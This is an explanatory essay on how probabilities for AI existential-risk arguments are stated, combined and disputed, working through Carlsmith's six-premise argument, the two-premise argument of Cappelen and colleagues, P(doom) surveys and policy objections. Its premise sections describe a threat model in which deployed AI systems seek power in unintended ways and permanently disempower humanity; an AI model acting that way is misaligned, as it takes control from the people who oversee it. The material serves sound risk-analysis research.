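# Credences in the premises of AI-risk arguments: how they are stated, disputed and combined

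## Credences, odds and the arguments they are applied to

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) usually depend on several premises about the future. These may be that companies will be able to build AI systems of a certain kind, that such systems will be hard to control, and that the resulting failures will be too large to repair. Nobody can yet verify these claims, so researchers assign a probability to each premise and from these calculate a probability for the conclusion.

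The calculation is useful to a reader who finds the first premise of such an argument nearly certain, the second plausible and the third doubtful, and wants to know how confident to be in the conclusion. Logic alone helps only a reader who is certain of every premise. For anyone less certain, doubts about the steps add up. A reader who is 90% confident of each of six premises, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 53% confident that all six hold.

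### Credence, odds and conditional credence

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is unlikely but would not be very surprised by it. A credence can differ from the physical chance of an event. For example, a coin that has already landed is either heads or tails, but 0.5 is a sensible credence in heads for anyone who has not seen it.

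Betting is the most familiar way to give a credence a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple version, in which a person with a credence of 0.2 in a claim finds it acceptable to pay $20 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. The link between credences and bets is loose, because a person who hates gambling may refuse the bet whatever she thinks of the claim, and nobody could collect the winnings on human extinction. A rival account that doesn't need bets treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

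The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial. A credence of 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the denial, so the odds are 1 to 4. Odds of x to y convert back to a probability of x/(x + y), so odds of 1 to 4 give 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, odds of 1 to 4 become −2, even odds become 0, and odds of 4 to 1 become +2. Differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% are easier to see on this scale than in percentages. A fall from 50% to 20% and a fall from 1% to about 0.25% are equally large in log-odds, because each divides the odds by four.

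A conditional credence is the credence a person would give a claim on the supposition that another claim is true. For a fair die, the credence that it shows a one is 1/6, but on the supposition that it shows an odd number, it is 1/3. Conditional credence is written P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A", and is related to ordinary credences by the formula P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), so long as P(A) is above zero. Philosophers dispute whether this formula defines conditional credence or states a rule that conditional credences ought to obey, but the arithmetic is the same either way. Supposing a claim does not require believing it, so a reader who thinks the first premise of an argument is false can still estimate how likely the second would be if the first were true. Assessing a many-step argument requires estimates of this kind.

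### Three rules for combining them

Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a claim that must be true gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. One traditional defence of these axioms starts from the fact that a bettor who breaks them can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. Given those credences, she considers $75 a fair price for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and exactly one bet pays out, so she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

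Three further rules follow from the axioms and the formula for conditional credence. To illustrate them, let A be the claim that developers build very powerful AI this century, and C the claim that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. The example uses invented credences of 0.8 in A and 0.25 in C given A.

The **chain rule** gives the probability that several claims are all true:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

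0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

Each further premise adds a factor equal to its probability given all the earlier premises, so the third factor is the probability of the third premise given the first two. A probability calculated this way is a chain estimate.

The **law of total probability** gives the probability of one claim by adding up the different ways in which it could come true. If the reader also has a credence of 0.05 in catastrophe on the supposition that developers never build very powerful AI, then:

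P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

(0.8 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.21

The second term represents the residual scenarios, which are ways the outcome could happen that the argument's premises do not cover. In this example, they are scenarios in which weaker AI systems cause the damage. A chain estimate omits this term.

**Bayes' rule** governs the response to evidence. In its odds form it uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

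odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

(1 to 4) × 4 = 1 to 1

A reader with a credence of 0.2 in a claim, or odds of 1:4, who then meets evidence four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, should multiply those odds by four and move to 1:1, a credence of 0.5. In base-2 log-odds, the multiplication becomes an addition, −2 + 2 = 0. This is convenient for a long series of updates, but Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, puts more weight on how log-odds make the strength of a piece of evidence easier to grasp, because the same evidence always adds the same amount, whatever the reader's starting credence.

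### A six-premise argument

Joseph Carlsmith breaks the worry about misaligned AI into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, confer great power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system. It need not be superintelligent, or even match humans at every task.

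A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A thermostat does not come close enough to this to qualify. Neither does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request, since it does not use the plan to choose its own actions. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does qualify. The third property is strategic awareness, which a planner has if its models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether those models would allow the planner to answer a question such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human can. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

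With that term in place, the six premises are these, all of them about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use are much harder to build than APS systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
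4. Some deployed APS systems encounter situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and the damage is very large (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion in total, in 2021 dollars).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

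Each premise after the first is marked as conditional on the ones before it. The fifth, for example, concerns how likely permanent disempowerment is if the first four are true. A reader who thinks the fourth is far-fetched still has to assume it when judging the fifth.

Several of the premises are easy to misread. In the second, there can be "incentives" to build systems with dangerous properties even if nobody wants those properties for their own sake. Carlsmith compares a market in which people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable. There are then incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. The third premise is a comparison, so it can be true even if safe APS systems are possible to build, provided the unsafe but tempting kind is much easier to build. The fifth can be true without a single dominant AI, since many competing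 systems would also satisfy it if humans were permanently left without power.

A person could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of control over its own future, and it need not involve extinction. Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Someone who expects the AI systems that take over to create a good future might deny that their takeover meets this definition.

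Carlsmith gave a credence for each premise and multiplied them to get an estimate of about 5%, which he had raised to above 10% by May 2022. He asked readers to treat the figures as tentative, called them subjective and unstable, and granted that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for something like a prediction market. He still gave numbers because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" convey less of what the author believes and make productive disagreement harder.

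### A two-premise argument

A much shorter argument comes from three philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case to two claims:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues use this argument to frame their analysis, and most of their paper is about how either premise could fail. Much depends on three definitions. "Extremely powerful" AI has whatever capabilities it would need to threaten humanity's survival. Humanity is "destroyed" if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose so much autonomy that they can no longer make meaningful choices. This excludes a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The period in question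 is a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's ends in 2070.

The two-premise argument also does not specify how the destruction happens. It covers terrorists using a powerful AI as a weapon, as well as the one route that Carlsmith's premises describe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

Multiplying a person's credence in A (extremely powerful AI) by their conditional credence in D (destruction) given A gives their credence that both come true. Their credence in the second premise, "if A, then D", can be a different number, because logicians often read such a sentence as true whenever A is false. On that reading, a person with a credence of 0.8 in A and 0.25 in D given A should have a credence of 0.4 in the premise: 0.2 for the cases in which A is false, plus 0.2 for those in which A and D are both true. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.4 gives 0.32, but the credence that both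 A and D come true is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. Cappelen and colleagues use conditional credences when they estimate the chance of survival, judging each possible safeguard on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed.

### Why neither frequencies nor coherence supply the numbers

Some probabilities come from counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Physicists can check that figure against a large number of atoms. There is no comparable collection of civilisations that built APS systems, so nobody can count how many kept control of them. Waiting may not help with the later premises either, because if the fourth premise turns out false, nobody will observe what would have followed had it been true.

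An estimate based on how often similar things have happened depends on which respect counts as similar. To judge whether governments would contain a dangerous technology in time, one could look at the international agreements to ban chemical weapons, which Cappelen and colleagues mention as a model for a ban on AI research. One could also look at climate change, which Carlsmith uses as a warning. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote. The chemical weapons comparison supports a higher credence in containment than the climate comparison does, and counting cases doesn't settle which one to use.

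Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, describes it for a person's life expectancy. The right group to compare someone with seems to depend on all the evidence relevant to how long that person will live, yet it is unclear how to decide which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities. Frequencies can still inform a credence about AI, but only after someone has judged which cases resemble the case of AI.

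Even for the first premise, the evidence Carlsmith listed in 2021 consisted largely of other forecasts. In one of these, a survey, experts gave a median probability of above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was worded, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. Their median for the full automation of labour by the same year was 3% or 10%, again depending on the wording. Carlsmith called these views notably inconsistent and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

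The probability axioms constrain how credences fit together but barely constrain which credences someone starts with. A reader who gives each of the six premises 0.9, assuming the earlier ones hold, is coherent, and so is one who gives each of them 0.1, though the first arrives at about 53% for all six together and the second at one in a million. The axioms alone also don't determine how much a given piece of evidence should change someone's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, with some coherent starting credences, seeing a hundred ravens, all black, should make someone less confident that the next will be black, even though it seems obvious that they should become more confident. In *Probability theory and epistemology*, Loewer (1998) reports that some critics complain that almost any reasoning can be made to satisfy the probabilistic conditions.

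Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, should constrain the starting credences. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent set. Objective Bayesians also require the credences to be unbiased, which they usually take to mean spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. The result then depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the two options are "all six premises are true" and "at least one is false", an even spread gives a credence of 1/2 that all six are true. If credence is instead split evenly between the truth and falsity of each premise in turn, given that the ones before it are true, that credence is 1/64.

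A reader can still use coherence to check whether her credences clash. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that developers will build very powerful AI and 0.25 that catastrophe follows if they do, but puts the overall probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.05. These credences are incoherent, because the first two imply an overall probability of at least 0.2. She could raise the overall figure or lower one of the other two. The probability axioms don't determine which she should change, so she has to go back to her reasons for each number.

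## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe refers to

Two people can compare their credences only if both are about the same claim. Figures for P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, often don't meet this condition. People who give these figures tend not to specify which outcome counts as doom or by when it would have to happen. They may also make different assumptions about the years in between, and only some of them adjust their figure for what other people think.

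### One set of beliefs, several figures

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.5 that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by 2070. If they do, she gives 0.3 to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. If they don't, she gives it 0.02, because weaker systems might still cause one. These numbers are invented, but the law of total probability turns them into an overall figure:

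(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.16

She also thinks that a quarter of these catastrophes would be extinctions and half would happen by 2060. Several colleagues whose judgement she trusts as much as her own put the risk by 2100 at 4% on average, and when she has to act she uses the midpoint between their figure and hers. Her beliefs support four other answers besides the 16%.

| What the figure refers to | Calculation | Figure |
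|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, on her own reading of the arguments | above | 16% |
| Extinction only | 0.16 × 1/4 | 4% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2060 | 0.16 × 1/2 | 8% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | her conditional credence | 30% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, counting her colleagues' opinions | (0.16 + 0.04) / 2 | 10% |

A person asked for her P(doom) can honestly say 4% or 30%, depending on what she takes the term to mean. If 4% is her probability of extinction, a colleague who says 10% and also means extinction thinks extinction is two and a half times as likely as she does. Matching figures can mislead too, because two people can give the same number for different outcomes.

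### Outcome, date, condition and standpoint

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They reserve "existential" for permanent losses, such as extinction or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

Forecasters give much lower probabilities to worse outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with accurate records on short-range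 questions) debated threats to humanity for four months. The AI specialists in the tournament gave a 12% probability to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only 3% to AI causing extinction by then.

Disempowerment is harder to define than either of those. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for reviewers of Carlsmith's report, one reviewer found the report clear overall but was unsure which futures would count as permanent disempowerment. The reviewer gave the example of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds take over the economy, and could see a case for answering either way. Carlsmith replied that it depended on whether the copies count as human and on how far people had intended the change. He also counted futures in which humans face no persecution but lack the resources to pursue their ends. Two people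 who agree on what will happen could therefore give different probabilities of disempowerment.

Deadlines vary just as widely, from 2070 in Carlsmith to a few thousand years in Cappelen and colleagues. A coherent person's credence can't fall when the deadline moves later, so their undated figure should be at least as high as any dated figure they give.

The conditions attached to a probability can change it substantially. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Anyone who expects governments to intervene and thereby reduce the risk should give a higher figure under that assumption. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that a condition such as "if nobody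 makes any further effort on safety" is less clear than it looks. It makes sense to ask how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI has no such baseline, because getting a system to do what its users want is also part of making a good product. People answering under this condition may therefore assume different amounts of ordinary engineering.

Standpoint is the easiest of the four to overlook. A person can report the probability that the arguments suggest to her, or one that also allows for her own fallibility and the opinions of others. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an "all-things-considered" probability should include the chance that the first assessment is wrong, and that this chance often dominates when the risk is small and the stakes are high. Participants in the tournament had no shared rule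 about this. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's lead author, recalls exchanges in which one person cited a philosopher's estimate and a superforecaster replied that this was an opinion and not evidence. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The method's designers argue that this draws out sincere estimates, but it also gives a forecaster some reason to report what she expects the others to say.

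### How wording and format change the answers

The most quoted figures come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in top-tier AI venues, and asked about extinction in several ways. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This version specified no date or condition, and it combined two outcomes. The median answer from the 1,321 researchers who responded to it was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures, and a journalist could report either number as what AI researchers think.

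The other wordings did not contradict this. AI Impacts announced the results in a post that DailyAI reproduced. It reported that, across four questions, the median was 5% or more and between a third and a half of respondents gave answers above 10%. It called the answers consistent.

Answers about timing were much less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, compares the survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task, 2047, with its median date for the full automation of labour, 2116. Carlsmith had noticed the same kind of mismatch in an earlier survey. Even with the definition fixed, the framing of the question moved estimates by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the previous round's, but different framings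 could produce a gap that large between two surveys even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparisons between Grace's four rounds, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, are therefore safest where the wording stays the same.

Kestin and Soares adapted the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard in March 2026 and got a median ten times as high as the researchers'. Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a discussion. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event and between 60% and 80% afterwards. Much of the gap with the researchers probably reflects who answered, since people chose to attend an event with that title and only 89 of about 180 attendees filled in both surveys.

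The form had also changed to include the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, and people chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. Five of the seven ranges lay above 20%, and the middle one was 40–60%, which contained the median before the talk. The lowest was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares coded as 2.5%, so they would have counted a credence of one in a million as one in forty. They acknowledge most of these differences, along with two years of AI progress between the surveys, but they can't tell from their data how much each one contributed.

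The largest known effect comes from a follow-up to the tournament. Its organisers surveyed college-educated members of the public, who gave a median probability of 2% to AI causing extinction by 2100 and 5% to extinction from any cause. They then showed the same sample examples of events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance of tails and a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the answer in percentages and 100 times lower than the lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

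The switch from percentages to odds can't be credited with all of this, because the team introduced the examples at the same time. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when his team removed the lowest examples from the list, several people simply chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than a particular magnitude. AI's share of the total extinction risk was similar in both sets of medians, at about two fifths in the first and half in the second, so respondents seem to have had a steadier view of how the risks compare than of how large they are. At the time of the interview, the team had not tried the method on experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with small probabilities.

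Other findings fit this. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament's organisers describe a known pattern in which people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. Format also affects how people read an estimate. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". A respondent who wants to convey that a risk is small may therefore give a lower probability in the 1-in-X format, though nobody has shown that this explains the follow-up's results.

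### Words, single figures, ranges and imprecise credences

Despite these problems, Open Philanthropy and Carlsmith both preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible" and "unlikely". An interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, shows why. Asked about extinction from AI on a *New York Times* podcast, she presented herself as an optimist and then put the probability at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. Without the number, her listeners could not have known that her optimism allowed for a risk that high.

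A single figure such as "15%" can look like a measurement. A range such as "1% to 20%" avoids that, but the speaker has to explain what it represents. It might be the span of expert opinion, the results of several models that the speaker takes seriously, or a guess about where her credence would end up after another year of study.

If the range reflects several models, the speaker can still calculate a single credence. Suppose she divides her confidence equally between three models that put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual rules for scoring forecasts reward her for reporting the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by her "true belief". The law of total probability supports the mean, since the 20% model contributes a third of 20% to her overall credence, however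 extreme it looks. Readers should know that nearly all of her 7% comes from that model.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a person with thin evidence should have an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probabilities rather than a single number. If her set runs from 5% to 20%, she would pay up to $5 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and would sell the same bet for $20 or more, but has no settled preference at prices in between. She updates each probability in the set separately on new evidence, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move her set from 5–20% to about 17–50%.

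A set of credences represents ignorance more faithfully than a single number does, but it can make decisions harder. If a safeguard is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 10%, someone whose set runs from 5% to 20% can't tell from her credences whether to adopt it. Someone with a single credence of 12% can, though her conclusion is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Resilience

A credence is resilient if new information would change it only a little. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss of each of two coins. One coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while the other has never been tossed and could have any bias. Both then land heads ten times in a row. If the person considered every possible bias equally likely before any tosses, their credence in heads should now be about 0.505 for the first coin and about 0.92 for the second.

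Two people with the same credence in catastrophe can likewise differ in how much they expect it to change. One person at 10% may expect that a year of reading will leave her at either 9% or 11%. Another thinks the reading has a 20% chance of raising his credence to 42% and will otherwise lower it to 2%. His present credence is also 10%, because (0.2 × 0.42) + (0.8 × 0.02) = 0.10. If they shared the same values and had to act today, they should do the same thing, but he has far more reason to read first if the decision can wait.

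The Harvard survey gives a rough picture of this. People who had heard little about the topic and people who had heard a great deal began with similar estimates. After the event, 60% of the 15 people who had heard little had raised their estimates, compared with 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers' views were the easiest to move, yet newcomers also reported the biggest rise in confidence, so feeling confident is a poor guide to resilience. The groups were small and heard one speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

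A credence can also be stable for bad reasons. The tournament's participants barely changed one another's credences in four months, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is because so little evidence about AI catastrophe is available. If no obtainable evidence could change a credence, it may be as stable as one based on a thousand coin tosses.

One way to test a figure is to ask in advance what would change it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. These updates reveal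 a difference in expectations that could not be seen in the starting figures. However, the sceptic's numbers are incoherent. If she gives a 1% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, her initial estimate should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what she claimed.

### Whether policy should use these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor, who work at Princeton, accept AI-risk forecasting as an academic exercise but object to its use in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability alone doesn't provide one, so the forecaster has to show where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources and reject each.

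Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past frequencies are not a sound basis for a probability of AI catastrophe because of the reference class problem. They grant that the problem is a matter of degree, since car insurers face a mild form of it and can still estimate risk well enough. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only for current technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject theory as a basis. Physicists can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and modelling the damage a large one would do, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

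Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record isn't enough reason to trust their unexplained estimates of rare events, because a record can't reveal skill at estimating such events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other does too but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts on one standard scoring rule and about a trillion on another.

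Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events below 1%, so the noise from the other questions cancels out and something like a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerns an event below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Karger's team is running experiments of roughly this kind on causes of death whose frequencies are on record. This weakens the claim that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating small risks, but it doesn't address the other point, that skill at estimating deaths from lightning and bee stings may not carry over to AI.

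The Metaculus reply focuses on what happens when people decline to give numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The reply treats these as forecasts in words, and raises the questions of how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of risk estimates the recommended policies would suit. It also cites Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while press commentary was divided. This example supports the reply less than it seems to, because the question resolved within weeks and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of that sort.

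The point about hidden judgements is stronger. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe costing 20. On expected costs alone, the safeguard is worth having if the probability of the catastrophe is above 5%. A government that rejects it on those grounds is therefore treating the probability as below 5%, even if nobody writes that down. Writing it down at least lets others challenge it.

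Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that a government can reject the safeguard without holding any view about the 5%. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others, so an official can refuse because nobody has met that burden. This argument can justify a refusal, but it doesn't support their claim that restrictions would probably make things worse. That claim compares the size of two risks, so it needs the same kind of support as the estimates they reject.

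## Multiplying credences along a chain of premises

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is the product of six credences. A reader who finds the result too high or too low can replace the credence she disputes with her own and multiply again. The table follows his original calculation from 2021. He later revised the estimate to above 10%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Supposes | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
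| 1. APS systems are feasible to build | nothing | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | premise 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | premises 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | premises 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | premises 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
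| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | premises 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Each number in the last column is itself a forecast. For example, the first four credences imply a 13.5% probability that all four premises come true, which would mean more than $1 trillion of damage. A reader who finds that figure absurd must disagree with at least one of the four credences, even if each looked reasonable on its own.

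Carlsmith gives reasons for his doubts at each step. He puts a 20% chance on the incentives premise being false, because collections of specialised systems might do the work that seems to call for planning and strategic awareness. On premise 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but thinks it may be much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Ordinary testing might also expose many of the unsafe systems before anyone wants to use them. He expects smaller failures to give warning before the damage reaches $1 trillion, which lowers his credence in premise 4. That sum is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he thinks people could still regain control afterwards.

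Halving any one credence in the chain halves the result. A reader who raises premise 3 from 40% to 80% and accepts Carlsmith's other credences arrives at 10.3%. Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, and he got about 40% when he entered high-end estimates for the premises.

### Using the wrong credences

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is conditional on premises 1 to 3 being true. He thinks their truth makes a very damaging failure much more likely, so his probability for premise 4 without that condition would be lower.

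Suppose a reader shares all of Carlsmith's views but enters her unconditional credences by mistake. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no premise can be true unless the earlier ones are. Her unconditional credence in each premise is then the running product from the table: 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The last figure is already the correct answer. If she multiplies all six, she gets about 0.0026%, or 1 in 38,000, because she has counted her doubt about the first premise six times, her doubt about the second five times, and so on.

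A milder form of the mistake is harder to notice. A reader might only partly suppose that the earlier premises are true, and give 25% to premise 4 and 20% to premise 5 instead of the 65% and 40% she would give if she fully supposed them. Her result would be about 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's. He lists this difficulty among the possible biases of his method, and it is part of a broader criticism that long chains of premises make estimates too low.

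An appendix to his report shows how a credence can change when the supposition changes. It gives a shorter argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones (35%), and deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). Carlsmith gives the second premise 40% in the longer argument, where he supposes strong incentives. He gives it less in the shorter one because he drops that supposition, and unsafe systems are less likely to tempt anyone if incentives are weak. Given his 80% credence in strong incentives, the two figures imply a credence of 15% in the premise if incentives are weak, since (0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.35.

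Likelihood ratios multiply odds, so they should not be multiplied into a chain of probabilities. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), a blogger works through eleven claims that would each undermine the case for catastrophe and arrives at a credence of 30.63%. He then multiplies this probability by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, which he calls Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios. They represent evidence such as superforecasters' low estimates. Converting 30.63% to odds of about 0.44 to 1 and multiplying by all three factors gives about 0.04 to 1, or 3.8%, where he got 2.76%. The error would have been much larger with a higher starting figure. As one commenter noticed, the three factors multiply to 0.09, so his method could not have produced an answer above 9% even if he had started at 100%.

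### Catastrophes outside the chain

The full calculation also needs a term for the residual scenarios, in which a catastrophe happens although one of the premises is false. If C is the claim that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, then:

P(C) = P(all six premises are true) + P(C and at least one premise is false)

The first term is the product, 5.1%. It needs no further factor, because the sixth premise is that the catastrophe happens. The second term can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound for P(C).

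Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises do not cover every case. Someone might build dangerous APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A developer might unintentionally deploy a system that did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that lack one of the three APS properties might also seek power. To cover such cases, he would add "a percentage point or two", which brings his total to between 6% and 7%. He calls this addition especially unprincipled.

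He gives a probability of 94.9% to at least one premise being false, so adding one or two points implies a credence of between 1% and 2% in catastrophe if that happens. That fits his remark that he would be far less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false. A reader who shares his credences in the premises but gives catastrophe a 10% chance if any of them is false would add 9.5 points. Her total would be 14.6%, mostly from scenarios that the six premises don't describe.

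C is a narrow claim. The extra point or two does not cover people using AI to gain power for bad ends, or misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. An estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI in general by 2070 would have to include both.

The 5.1% is a lower bound only in the sense that nobody can coherently accept Carlsmith's six conditional credences and give C less than that. It may still be far too high if building safe systems is much easier than he supposed.

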